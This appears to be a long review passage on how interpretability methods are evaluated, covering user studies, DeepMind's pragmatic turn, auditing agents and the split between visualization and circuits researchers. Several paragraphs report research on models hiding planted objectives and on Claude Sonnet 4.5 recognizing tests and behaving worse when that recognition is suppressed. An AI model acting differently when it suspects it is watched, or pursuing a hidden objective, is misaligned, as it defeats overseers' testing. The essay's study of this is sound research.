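*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) gave users a more definite task. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers tried to debug CLIP, a network that matches images with text. One version misclassified objects when someone had added a written word to the picture. Another gave women lower-status job titles than men, such as "nurse" instead of "doctor".

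The participants' tool used a sparse autoencoder to break CLIP's activations into features, and listed those that had contributed most to an answer. At first, participants could only look at the list, with example images for each feature. Later they could also steer the network by changing a feature's strength:

new strength = old strength × (1 + m)

Setting m to −1 switches the feature off, and setting m to 1 doubles it. A participant who suspected that a "woman" feature caused the answer "nurse" could switch the feature off and see whether the answer changed.

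Seven of the eight participants identified the problem involving written words, and all eight identified the gender bias. All eight corrected both problems by steering, even when they had not worked out what was wrong or which feature was responsible. They could see the right label, so they could keep changing features until the network produced it. Success at this task therefore doesn't show that they understood the network, just as a successful edit doesn't show that researchers have found where a fact is stored.

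The participants also corrected one picture at a time, and some warned that a fix might not work for other pictures or might cause new errors elsewhere. A tougher test would apply each participant's correction to pictures they had not seen. Labarta and colleagues acknowledged that practice might explain some of the change in how people reasoned, since everyone used the list before they could steer. They knew of only two earlier studies of steering that had measured anything about users. One, with 12 participants, focused on whether an interface was usable, and the other asked 190 people whether they could perceive the intended emotion in a model's text. Neither tested whether steering helped anyone make better decisions.

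### Teaching activation patching to beginners

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison with people who had no formal background in AI. The tool is a web page that lets them run activation patching on a language model with 70 billion parameters. It shows a grid with a row for each piece of the input text and a column for each layer. Each cell uses a technique called the logit lens to show the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. To patch an activation, the user drags a cell from the grid for one sentence onto the grid for another and sees whether the answer changes.

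The researchers randomly assigned 61 people to use PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive page that explains the parts of a transformer and runs a small model, GPT-2. Transformer Explainer was a demanding baseline because, in an earlier study by its makers, people who used it answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read blog posts or watched videos. Everyone then took a test with 13 multiple-choice questions.

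| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average test score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated ability to explain the material, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The difference in test scores was −1.22 questions (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34), which Lincroft and colleagues called inconclusive. The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 questions or more. However, the interval includes a substantial advantage for Transformer Explainer and excludes an advantage for PatchLens of more than about a third of a question. When the researchers put back six people they had excluded, mostly for repeating the entry survey until they qualified, the difference shrank to −0.54. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested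 in learning about AI at the start.

The self-ratings suggest why performance has to be measured separately. PatchLens users rated their ability to explain the material slightly higher than the other group rated theirs, but they answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the other group. Neither difference is statistically reliable, but a study that recorded only self-ratings would have slightly favored PatchLens.

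To be fair to both tools, the researchers tested only content that either could teach, such as the fact that a model produces text one piece at a time, and the difference between a confident answer and a correct one. This left out what only patching teaches, such as the fact that a model may contain information it doesn't use, and how an experiment can reveal this. A participant could therefore have learned a great deal about patching from PatchLens without scoring any higher. One question also referred to the model's "weights", a word that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. Without that question, the difference was −0.91 out of 12.

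Adding questions about patching would bias the test the other way, strongly in favor of PatchLens, because people who had never seen a patch would get them wrong. A better test would use a task that neither tool teaches directly. Researchers could show both groups a wrong answer from a model and ask which change to the prompt would correct it. If experimenting on activations gives people a better understanding of how models work, the people who did it should do better at this task than those who learned the names of the parts.

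Lincroft and colleagues took the result as evidence about what such a test measures. That is reasonable, but they would presumably have counted a higher score in favour of PatchLens. The test fairly compared how well the tools taught the basics, and patching showed no advantage there.

The clearest difference was that 21 PatchLens users wrote prompts from scratch, 78 in total, while only one Transformer Explainer user wrote any, and that person wrote one. But PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and each unit of its tutorial suggested that users try one of their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine people never ran anything else. The tutorial may therefore explain the difference, with patching adding little. Many prompts followed the tutorial's examples with new content, such as "the capital of australia is". One participant spent a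 long time on the dragging step and thought it had never worked.

### The turn to task-based tests

Some mechanistic researchers have also concluded that their methods should be judged by tasks. The most prominent statement of this view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team, which had worked on reverse engineering for years, had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on them. Nanda (2025), who leads the team and co-wrote the study of misleading patches with Makelov and Lange, said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December, that he had published the statement the day before.

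The team's central recommendation was to use proxy tasks, objective tasks that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test, usually because it concerns future models. The team also recommended starting with the simplest method, such as asking the model or training a probe, and developing something more complicated only if that fails. This amounts to asking for baselines, as visualization researchers had done for years.

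The team's main example was its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had judged the autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a small number of features. The researchers improved this figure but could not say what it meant, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. They had expected a classifier built on sparse features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget something.

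Raters in the study by Marks, Rager and colleagues had found sparse features much easier to interpret than neurons. The models and tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a feature that is easy to label is evidently not always useful. Google DeepMind still saw value in sparse autoencoders because they had helped researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place. The team thought a dataset designed for the purpose worked better when researchers already knew what to look for.

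Another example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

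This was useful even though nobody fully understood the model, but its usefulness depends on what caused the bad behaviour. The change may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may have disrupted the model in a way that produced the behaviour. Google DeepMind described ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. The 8% figure alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers with a practical goal still need mechanistic validation.

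*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the new approach but warns that the more researchers optimize a proxy task, the further it is likely to drift from the real goal. Google DeepMind had made the same point with the example of a lie detector that catches only models that state their intention to lie. The detector would score well on a test made up of such cases but miss models that hide their intention. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers pursue understanding and task performance together, task performance, which can be measured, eventually displaces understanding.

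A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that hardly anyone can predict what a major discovery will be useful for. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by naming tasks it would help with in ten years. This is a fair objection to requiring researchers to name a use before they start. It is weaker against Google DeepMind's proposal for exploratory research, which has researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, typically two weeks, and then look for a task to check what they have found. The task can test a prediction. For example, if researchers claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, they can remove it and see whether the model stops refusing.

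*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also claims that research aimed at understanding has already proved useful. Its examples include a 2013 method for explaining image networks, which its inventors used to build a leading classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for another type of language model. These cases show that research can become useful later and in unexpected places. But they are successes chosen to support an argument, with no record of how often similar research produced nothing useful and no way to tell whether engineers would have found the same improvements without it. Visualization researchers' expert case studies have the same weakness.

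Most of these tasks test a method without testing whether it helps its users. A probe's accuracy on new data does not show whether an engineer would make better decisions with the probe. The mechanistic researchers adopted the visualization community's concern with usefulness but rarely compared people who had a tool with people who did not.

### Searching for a planted objective

Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise, which Samuel Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to a user study. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and teams with different access to the model then tried to discover it. Google DeepMind cited the exercise as a proxy task that is fundamentally about understanding. The exercise combines features of both standards, since the auditors are people working on a realistic problem, and their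 conclusion is a claim about the network that someone can check against a known answer, which ordinary audits lack.

An auditing exercise with only a few teams can show that auditors are able to find a planted objective, and how they did it, but not how much a particular tool improved their chances. Suppose three teams can examine the model's internals, three can only talk to it, and only the first three find the objective. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so if access made no difference and three teams were better than the others, random assignment would still give access to exactly those three once in 20 times. With fewer teams, or a single exception, the pattern could more easily arise by chance.

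If one group had several tools that the other lacked, even a perfect result would not show which tool helped. Teams would also have to search for more than one objective, because a method that works well on one may fail on another. Success with a planted objective may not carry over to one that a model acquires by accident in training, which could be harder to recognize.

Running many more exercises with people would be difficult. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, which some of the same researchers wrote, notes that human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there are too few experts to recruit. The researchers therefore built auditing agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out many steps by themselves.

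### AI agents as users

An agent can start each exercise with no memory of the last, so researchers can give it a tool in half of the runs and withhold it in the other half. They can repeat this hundreds of times with less effort than finding a second team of experts. The result looks like a controlled comparison, with a task, a baseline and a measure of performance, but it is unclear whether it is still a user study.

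A test in which AI agents use the tool is not a user study in the usual sense, because a user study records what people do. Whether this matters depends on who the tool is for. If a company plans to have agents audit its models, the agents are the intended users, and testing them on realistic audits meets Doshi-Velez and Kim's strictest requirement, except that the users are not human. If the tool is for engineers, the agents are stand-ins, and researchers need evidence that they respond to tools as engineers do. Zimmermann and colleagues provided such evidence by checking their program against people's answers.

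*Agentic-imodels* (2026) measures interpretability without testing people. A coding agent repeatedly revises models for analysing data, and a language model tests how well agents can interpret them. Models with better interpretability scores also led to better results when agents used them for other work, so the score measures something useful to agents. The researchers said it was unclear how well the score measures whether people can interpret the models, and left this to future user studies. There is good reason to expect a difference between agents and people, since a language model would probably have had no trouble with the short formula that seems to have overloaded people in the apartment study.

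Agents don't necessarily benefit from tools either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce circuit analyses that people had already done. The agent could run experiments on the network and made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. A simpler system that produced its analysis in one step did about as well. Neither consistently matched the human analyses, though both came reasonably close.

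Without the one-step baseline, the agent's results would have suggested that experimenting helped. The researchers warned that the comparison had serious limitations. A published analysis is a questionable standard for scoring an agent, since Shi and colleagues found that several published circuits fail strict tests, and an agent that discovered something new could lose points for disagreeing with it. The published analysis may also have been in the language model's training data. A circuit that someone had built into a network would make a better test, because the right answer would be known and could be kept secret.

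The large number of runs can also mislead. A thousand runs of one agent give a precise estimate of how that agent performs with the tool, but a different language model, or the next version of the same one, might perform differently. To draw conclusions about agents in general, researchers would need to test many of them. They would then face a shortage like that of auditing teams, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and those models may have similar weaknesses.

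In most uses researchers have proposed, a person still reads the agent's report and decides what to do. A study that ends with the agent's answer can't show whether that person will notice when the answer is wrong. In the experiments with apartments and meals, people often didn't notice wrong answers.

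## Whether the difference in standards kept the communities apart

Visualization and circuits researchers wanted different kinds of evidence, but that doesn't establish why they worked apart. Groups can disagree about evidence and still work together, or separate for other reasons. Testing the explanation requires knowing how separate the groups were and whether the difference in standards came before the separation.

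### Measuring the separation

Two communities are separate if their members seldom cite each other, publish in different venues, write few papers together and don't review each other's work. Some of these signs can be present without the others, since researchers may cite people they never write with. Reviewing is the hardest to observe because most journals keep reviewers' names secret.

Nobody seems to have measured how often visualization and circuits researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this for AI safety and AI ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, used keywords to classify authors as working on safety, ethics or both, and linked authors who had written papers together. In their network, 83.1% of the links joined authors with the same classification.

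A percentage like this means little without a baseline. Suppose 950 visualization researchers and 50 circuits researchers chose their co-authors at random. If p is the circuits researchers' share of the total, then:

expected share of links within a group = p² + (1 − p)² = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905

If circuits researchers made up 5% of a field with two groups and everyone chose co-authors at random, about 90% of the links would still join people from the same group. To account for this, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the authors' labels 1,000 times, and the real figure was clearly higher than chance would produce. For a small group, a better measure is how often its members write with each other. In this example, chance would make only 5% of a circuits researcher's links internal. The true share was surely far higher, if only because people usually write with their colleagues; *Zoom In* had six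 authors, all at OpenAI. Co-authorship would therefore show a separation even if standards of evidence had nothing to do with it.

The same method would also miss much of the relevant work. The twelve conferences include no visualization venue, and Roytburg and Miller left out preprints. *Mechanist* (2026) describes mechanistic research as spread over preprints, conference papers and blogs, some of which academic databases don't index. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a keyword search for "mechanistic interpretability" returns papers unrelated to AI, but adding "neural networks" excludes relevant ones.

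Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and found that citation and co-authorship between scientific fields were growing. Jacovi also remarked that communities in different fields seldom interact or share venues, but only to explain why the papers were hard to collect. The analysis treats computer science as a single field, so it would count a paper from IEEE VIS and a paper on circuits as belonging to the same field. The belief that the two communities worked apart therefore rests mostly on where they published and who their co-authors were, and nobody has tested it against a baseline.

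### How standards could have divided them

The best argument for the standards explanation is that a reviewer from either group could have admired the other group's work and still recommended rejecting it. An IEEE VIS reviewer reading the curve detector research would have looked for an intended user, a problem that this user has, and some sign that the design helps, none of which the research includes. A circuits researcher reviewing Summit would have wanted to know whether the tench score falls when someone switches off the hand channels, which the paper doesn't show.

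This is plausible, but confirming it would require rejected papers and their reviews, and none have come to light. The closest thing to testimony is in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues complained that evaluations tended to reward usefulness over truth. They also sensed some anxiety among interpretability researchers that others found their work too qualitative and did not take it seriously. But visualization researchers relied heavily on case studies, so they were unlikely to object to qualitative work as such. The criticism sounds more like that of machine-learning researchers who wanted benchmarks.

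In practice, the visualization community also asked for less than its standard implied. Most of the papers that Subramonyam and Hullman analysed relied on case studies and did not measure users' performance. To publish at a visualization conference, a circuits researcher would probably have needed a tool and a few experts willing to try it, a modest demand for a group that built its own interactive software.

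The VISxAI workshop asked for even less evidence. Its organisers invited "explainables", interactive articles that explain how an AI technique works, and suggested a Distill-style blog post as one possible format (VISxAI, 2019). They did not ask for a user study. Authors could attach a traditional paper, but reviewers were free to ignore it. The organisers had also invited authors to submit extended versions of the previous year's best work to Distill. An article on curve detectors would have suited this workshop well, so standards of evidence can hardly have kept circuits researchers out of it.

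In July 2021, the editors of Distill, a journal that both groups read, stopped taking new papers for a year and said the pause might become indefinite (Distill, 2021). They explained that they were volunteers and that several of them had burned out. For some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours helping authors with diagrams and writing, and then had to decide whether to accept the result. Critics also objected that the journal published too many articles by its own editors.

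The editors did not give disagreement about evidence as a reason for ending the journal. Olah and Cammarata drafted the announcement with two others, and in it they advised authors to publish their work themselves or submit it to venues such as VISxAI. Circuits researchers who thought visualization researchers applied the wrong standard would have had little reason to send authors there. However, people don't usually air such disagreements in a farewell notice, and the editors were explaining the end of a journal, not the relations between two communities.

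### A keynote and a list of thanks

*Zoom In* began as a talk to visualization researchers. Olah gave the keynote, "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks", at VISxAI in Vancouver on 21 October 2019, almost five months before Distill published the article. The abstract presented circuits research as something that new visualizations had made possible, just as the microscope had made cell biology possible. Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2017 case for testing explanations with people, had given the VISxAI keynote in 2018.

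At least one speaker at the 2019 workshop published interventions on a network soon afterwards. Jesse Vig presented a visualization of attention in the language model BERT at the workshop, and six months later was the lead author of the study that used causal mediation to trace gender bias through a language model.

The acknowledgements in *Zoom In* include many people from visualization research. Olah and colleagues particularly thank Arvind Satyanarayan, who had co-written *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and Martin Wattenberg, the co-founder of PAIR, for comments on the essay's framing and on the nature of scientific research. These comments may well have covered the passage that contrasts user studies with natural science. They also thank Fred Hohman, who led the work on Summit, and Hendrik Strobelt. Both had helped organise the workshop in Vancouver, and three of its presenters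 are also in the acknowledgements.

Thanking people doesn't show that they agreed or worked together. Olah and colleagues thanked neuroscientists at greater length than visualization researchers, and more specifically, for pointing out weaknesses in their methods. Brian Wandell, for example, had criticized them in 2019 for not using tuning curves, which plot how strongly a neuron responds as a stimulus changes, and had stressed the importance of families of neurons. This gives the standards explanation some support, because circuits researchers seem to have turned to neuroscience more than to visualization for advice on evidence.

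Satyanarayan also hosted a talk by Olah at MIT, "Interpretability and Safety", for human-computer interaction researchers, according to the undated announcement in MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar*. Besides how networks detect things, the abstract covered whether the same techniques could help people audit a network or give feedback on how it reaches a decision. A visualization researcher could have asked these questions, and a user study could help answer them.

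This amount of contact doesn't rule out separation, because a few people can provide most of the links between two groups. Such links may be strong, but they depend on those people staying interested. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. A few names also recur in the contacts between visualization and circuits researchers, and Distill was one of the main places where they met. In an editorial, Distill (2018) said that social ties in its small community created conflicts of interest, so it often had to bring in independent editors.

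### Perturber, a tool from both communities

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues thanked Stefan Sietzen, one of the presenters, who had shown a program for making feature visualizations in a web browser. He had also given detailed feedback in the Circuits project's channel on Distill's Slack workspace, and they wrote that they looked forward to including his work in their series. Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) presented a visualization tool called Perturber at Pacific Graphics, a computer graphics conference, in their paper *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*. They thanked Olah and Cammarata for discussions early in the project. One co-author was Judy Borowski, who had led the first experiment on whether feature visualizations help people predict how a channel responds.

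Perturber shows a three-dimensional scene, such as a dog on a lawn, and feeds the picture to InceptionV1. The user can turn the dog, blur the background, remove the fur texture or gradually change the dog into a cat. As the user moves the sliders, Perturber updates the network's top five answers and maps of where chosen neurons are active. Each neuron appears as a feature visualization. There are too many neurons to show at once, so the researchers offered groups that the Circuits project had already identified and others that they found with Summit. Users can also compare the ordinary network with one trained to resist small changes designed to fool it.

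Five machine-learning researchers tried the tool, most for about an hour, and three were or became co-authors of the paper. This is a typical expert case study, with the usual weakness that people were judging something they had helped to make. The other two participants were evidently Robert Geirhos and Roland Zimmermann, whom the paper thanks for taking part and who later led critical studies of feature visualization. One participant found the feature visualizations hard to interpret and suggested adding photographs, which fits Borowski's experimental results from the year before.

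Sietzen and colleagues then tested their users' observations, which was unusual for a visualization paper. Users had noticed that the network trained to resist small changes seemed easily confused by a different background. The researchers tested this on photographs with misleading backgrounds, using networks of another design. The resistant network classified 12.3% correctly and the standard one 22.3%, while guessing would have given 11.1%. Users had also noticed that the resistant network was sensitive to rotation. Its scores varied more than the standard network's as an object turned, for three of the four objects tested.

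Subramonyam and Hullman found very few checks of this kind in their sample, but Sietzen and colleagues' check still falls short of what circuits researchers asked for. They changed the images and measured the network's answers but did not intervene on the neurons that Perturber displays, so they showed that the weakness exists but not what inside the network causes it. They also did not compare users with and without Perturber. The paper met neither standard in full, but it does show that the same people could work with both communities and combine their methods by running some extra experiments.

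### Other explanations and when they began

The groups already had different standards in October 2019, when they were in close contact. Because this difference stayed the same, it can't by itself explain why they later had less to do with each other. Several other things changed in that time.

| Explanation | When it took effect | Evidence that it kept the groups apart |
|---|---|---|
| Different purposes and audiences | From the start | Moderate: both groups stated their purposes, but these also shaped their standards |
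| Different standards of evidence | By 2019 | Weak to moderate: plausible, but no known rejections, and contact continued |
| Moves to OpenAI and Anthropic | By 2020 and 2021 | Moderate: the dates fit, but people also worked together across companies |
| Shift from image to language models | 2021 | Weak: visualization researchers studied language models too |
| Distill's pause | July 2021 | Moderate for later years, none for earlier ones |
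| AI-safety motives, funding and forums | Mostly from 2021 | Strong for a similar split, indirect for this one |

Differences in purpose are the hardest to separate from differences in standards. PAIR studied particular groups of people because it wanted to help them, and the circuits researchers studied the network because they wanted to know how it works. If each group chose its standard to suit its purpose, the standard may have had little effect of its own. A better test would be whether researchers who shared a purpose but disagreed about evidence stayed in touch. Perturber is the nearest example, since it had the same goal as the circuits research, which was to understand InceptionV1. The two teams did stay in touch, which counts slightly in favour of purpose as the more important factor.

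Changes of employer probably mattered too. PAIR and Olah's group had both been part of Google Brain, where people could meet without arranging it. By the time *Zoom In* appeared, the circuits researchers were at OpenAI, and several later moved to Anthropic. Researchers could still collaborate across companies, as Google and OpenAI authors did on the Activation Atlas in 2019, but new joint projects are harder to start when each company has its own models and secrets. This explanation rests on the timing, since none of the people involved seems to have given it as a reason.

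The shift to language models does not explain the separation well, because visualization researchers were moving in the same direction. The programme of VISxAI in 2019 already included two presentations on attention in language-processing networks, and one of PAIR's own studies examined neurons in BERT. Pictures, which feature visualizations had made central to circuits research, do matter less when the evidence consists of changes in a model's scores for the next word, but a common interest in language models could still have brought the groups together.

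When Distill paused in the middle of 2021, researchers lost a place to publish interactive work for both audiences. The pause cannot explain any separation between the communities before then. The journal also allowed existing series to continue, so circuits researchers did not lose it immediately.

### A similar split without a difference in methods

The most detailed social history of the circuits community, *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), covers its relations with a different neighbour, natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. It describes how the circuits community came to study language models without engaging the NLP researchers who were already doing so. Those researchers had had their own popular workshop since 2018. They analysed individual neurons and attention heads and often checked their findings with causal interventions.

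The two groups therefore had similar methods, and an NLP researcher could have reviewed a circuits paper by a familiar standard, but they still worked apart. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to culture. Many people joined mechanistic interpretability from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they mostly shared results on blogs and forums, in online chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people concerned about AI safety argued against publishing at all, in case the findings helped companies build more dangerous systems.

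Many NLP researchers did not know about this work. When they found out, some complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing established tools. For example, a popular guide credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper on editing facts, although Vig and colleagues had used it two years earlier. Guides for beginners often started their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so new researchers could enter the field without learning that the older work existed. Charities connected to effective altruism helped the new community grow by giving millions of dollars in grants.

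This comparison is the strongest reason to doubt that standards were decisive. If two communities can separate while using much the same methods, separation doesn't require a difference in standards. Having its own forums, funding and training route may be enough to separate a community. Someone who learned the subject from AI-safety forums after 2021 would have been as unlikely to come across papers from NLP conferences as from IEEE VIS.

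But the comparison has limits. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not discuss visualization researchers, and the culture they describe grew mainly after the first circuits articles, which appeared in a public journal with an open invitation to join the discussion. They also assigned papers to communities partly by the authors' backgrounds and connections, which is reasonable in a social history but makes some of the separation true by definition. Their evidence is mostly papers and social media posts, without counts of citations or joint work. A difference in standards could also have contributed to one split even though it was not needed for another.

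In the same history, the origin of the term "mechanistic interpretability" favours the standards explanation. Olah coined it to distinguish circuits research from saliency maps, at a time when researchers increasingly doubted the maps' reliability. He was distinguishing methods by how well they describe the network. But saliency maps came largely from computer vision, and the distinction did not separate Olah from visualization researchers who built tools on feature visualizations. By 2024, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the term had lost most of this meaning, and researchers in the older NLP community had begun to use it for their own work.

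### User studies in a mechanistic interpretability course

More recently, some circuits researchers have begun to teach both standards together. The research group of David Bau, a co-author of the causal-tracing study, offers a course in which students look inside language models for concepts from other disciplines. In Bau Lab's *Week 10*, students learn to design studies with people, described in the teaching notes as "the gold standard" for showing that a finding is meaningful. They learn Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation and how to measure performance, not just trust. The main example is a study in which four grandmasters tried to learn concepts extracted from the chess program AlphaZero, solving positions before and after studying examples.

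The same notes call for causal interventions and for checks against a network with random weights. They tell students to put faithfulness first if an explanation can't be both faithful and easy to believe. User studies come last on their checklist, marked "if feasible", though the notes recommend even a study of three to five people. A study that small could expose a confusing explanation, but it would rarely settle whether an explanation improves performance. With five people in each group, the controlled comparison described earlier would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way, more than twice the size of the benefit. The course treats user studies as a normal part of circuits research but gives them less weight than visualization researchers would.

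Researchers at Northeastern University have also begun to study the people who use these methods. Their *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites researchers to interviews of 15 to 30 minutes about their experiences with mechanistic interpretability, including what they find difficult and what they would like to use it for. One of the investigators, Gwenyth Lincroft, later led the controlled comparison of PatchLens. Such interviews belong to the first level of Munzner's model, where designers find out what problem their users have before they build anything, and can't show whether a method works. The sheet sets out a plan and reports no results, but it is a sign that circuits researchers, who for years were the experts interpreting the pictures, are now also users whom others want to study.
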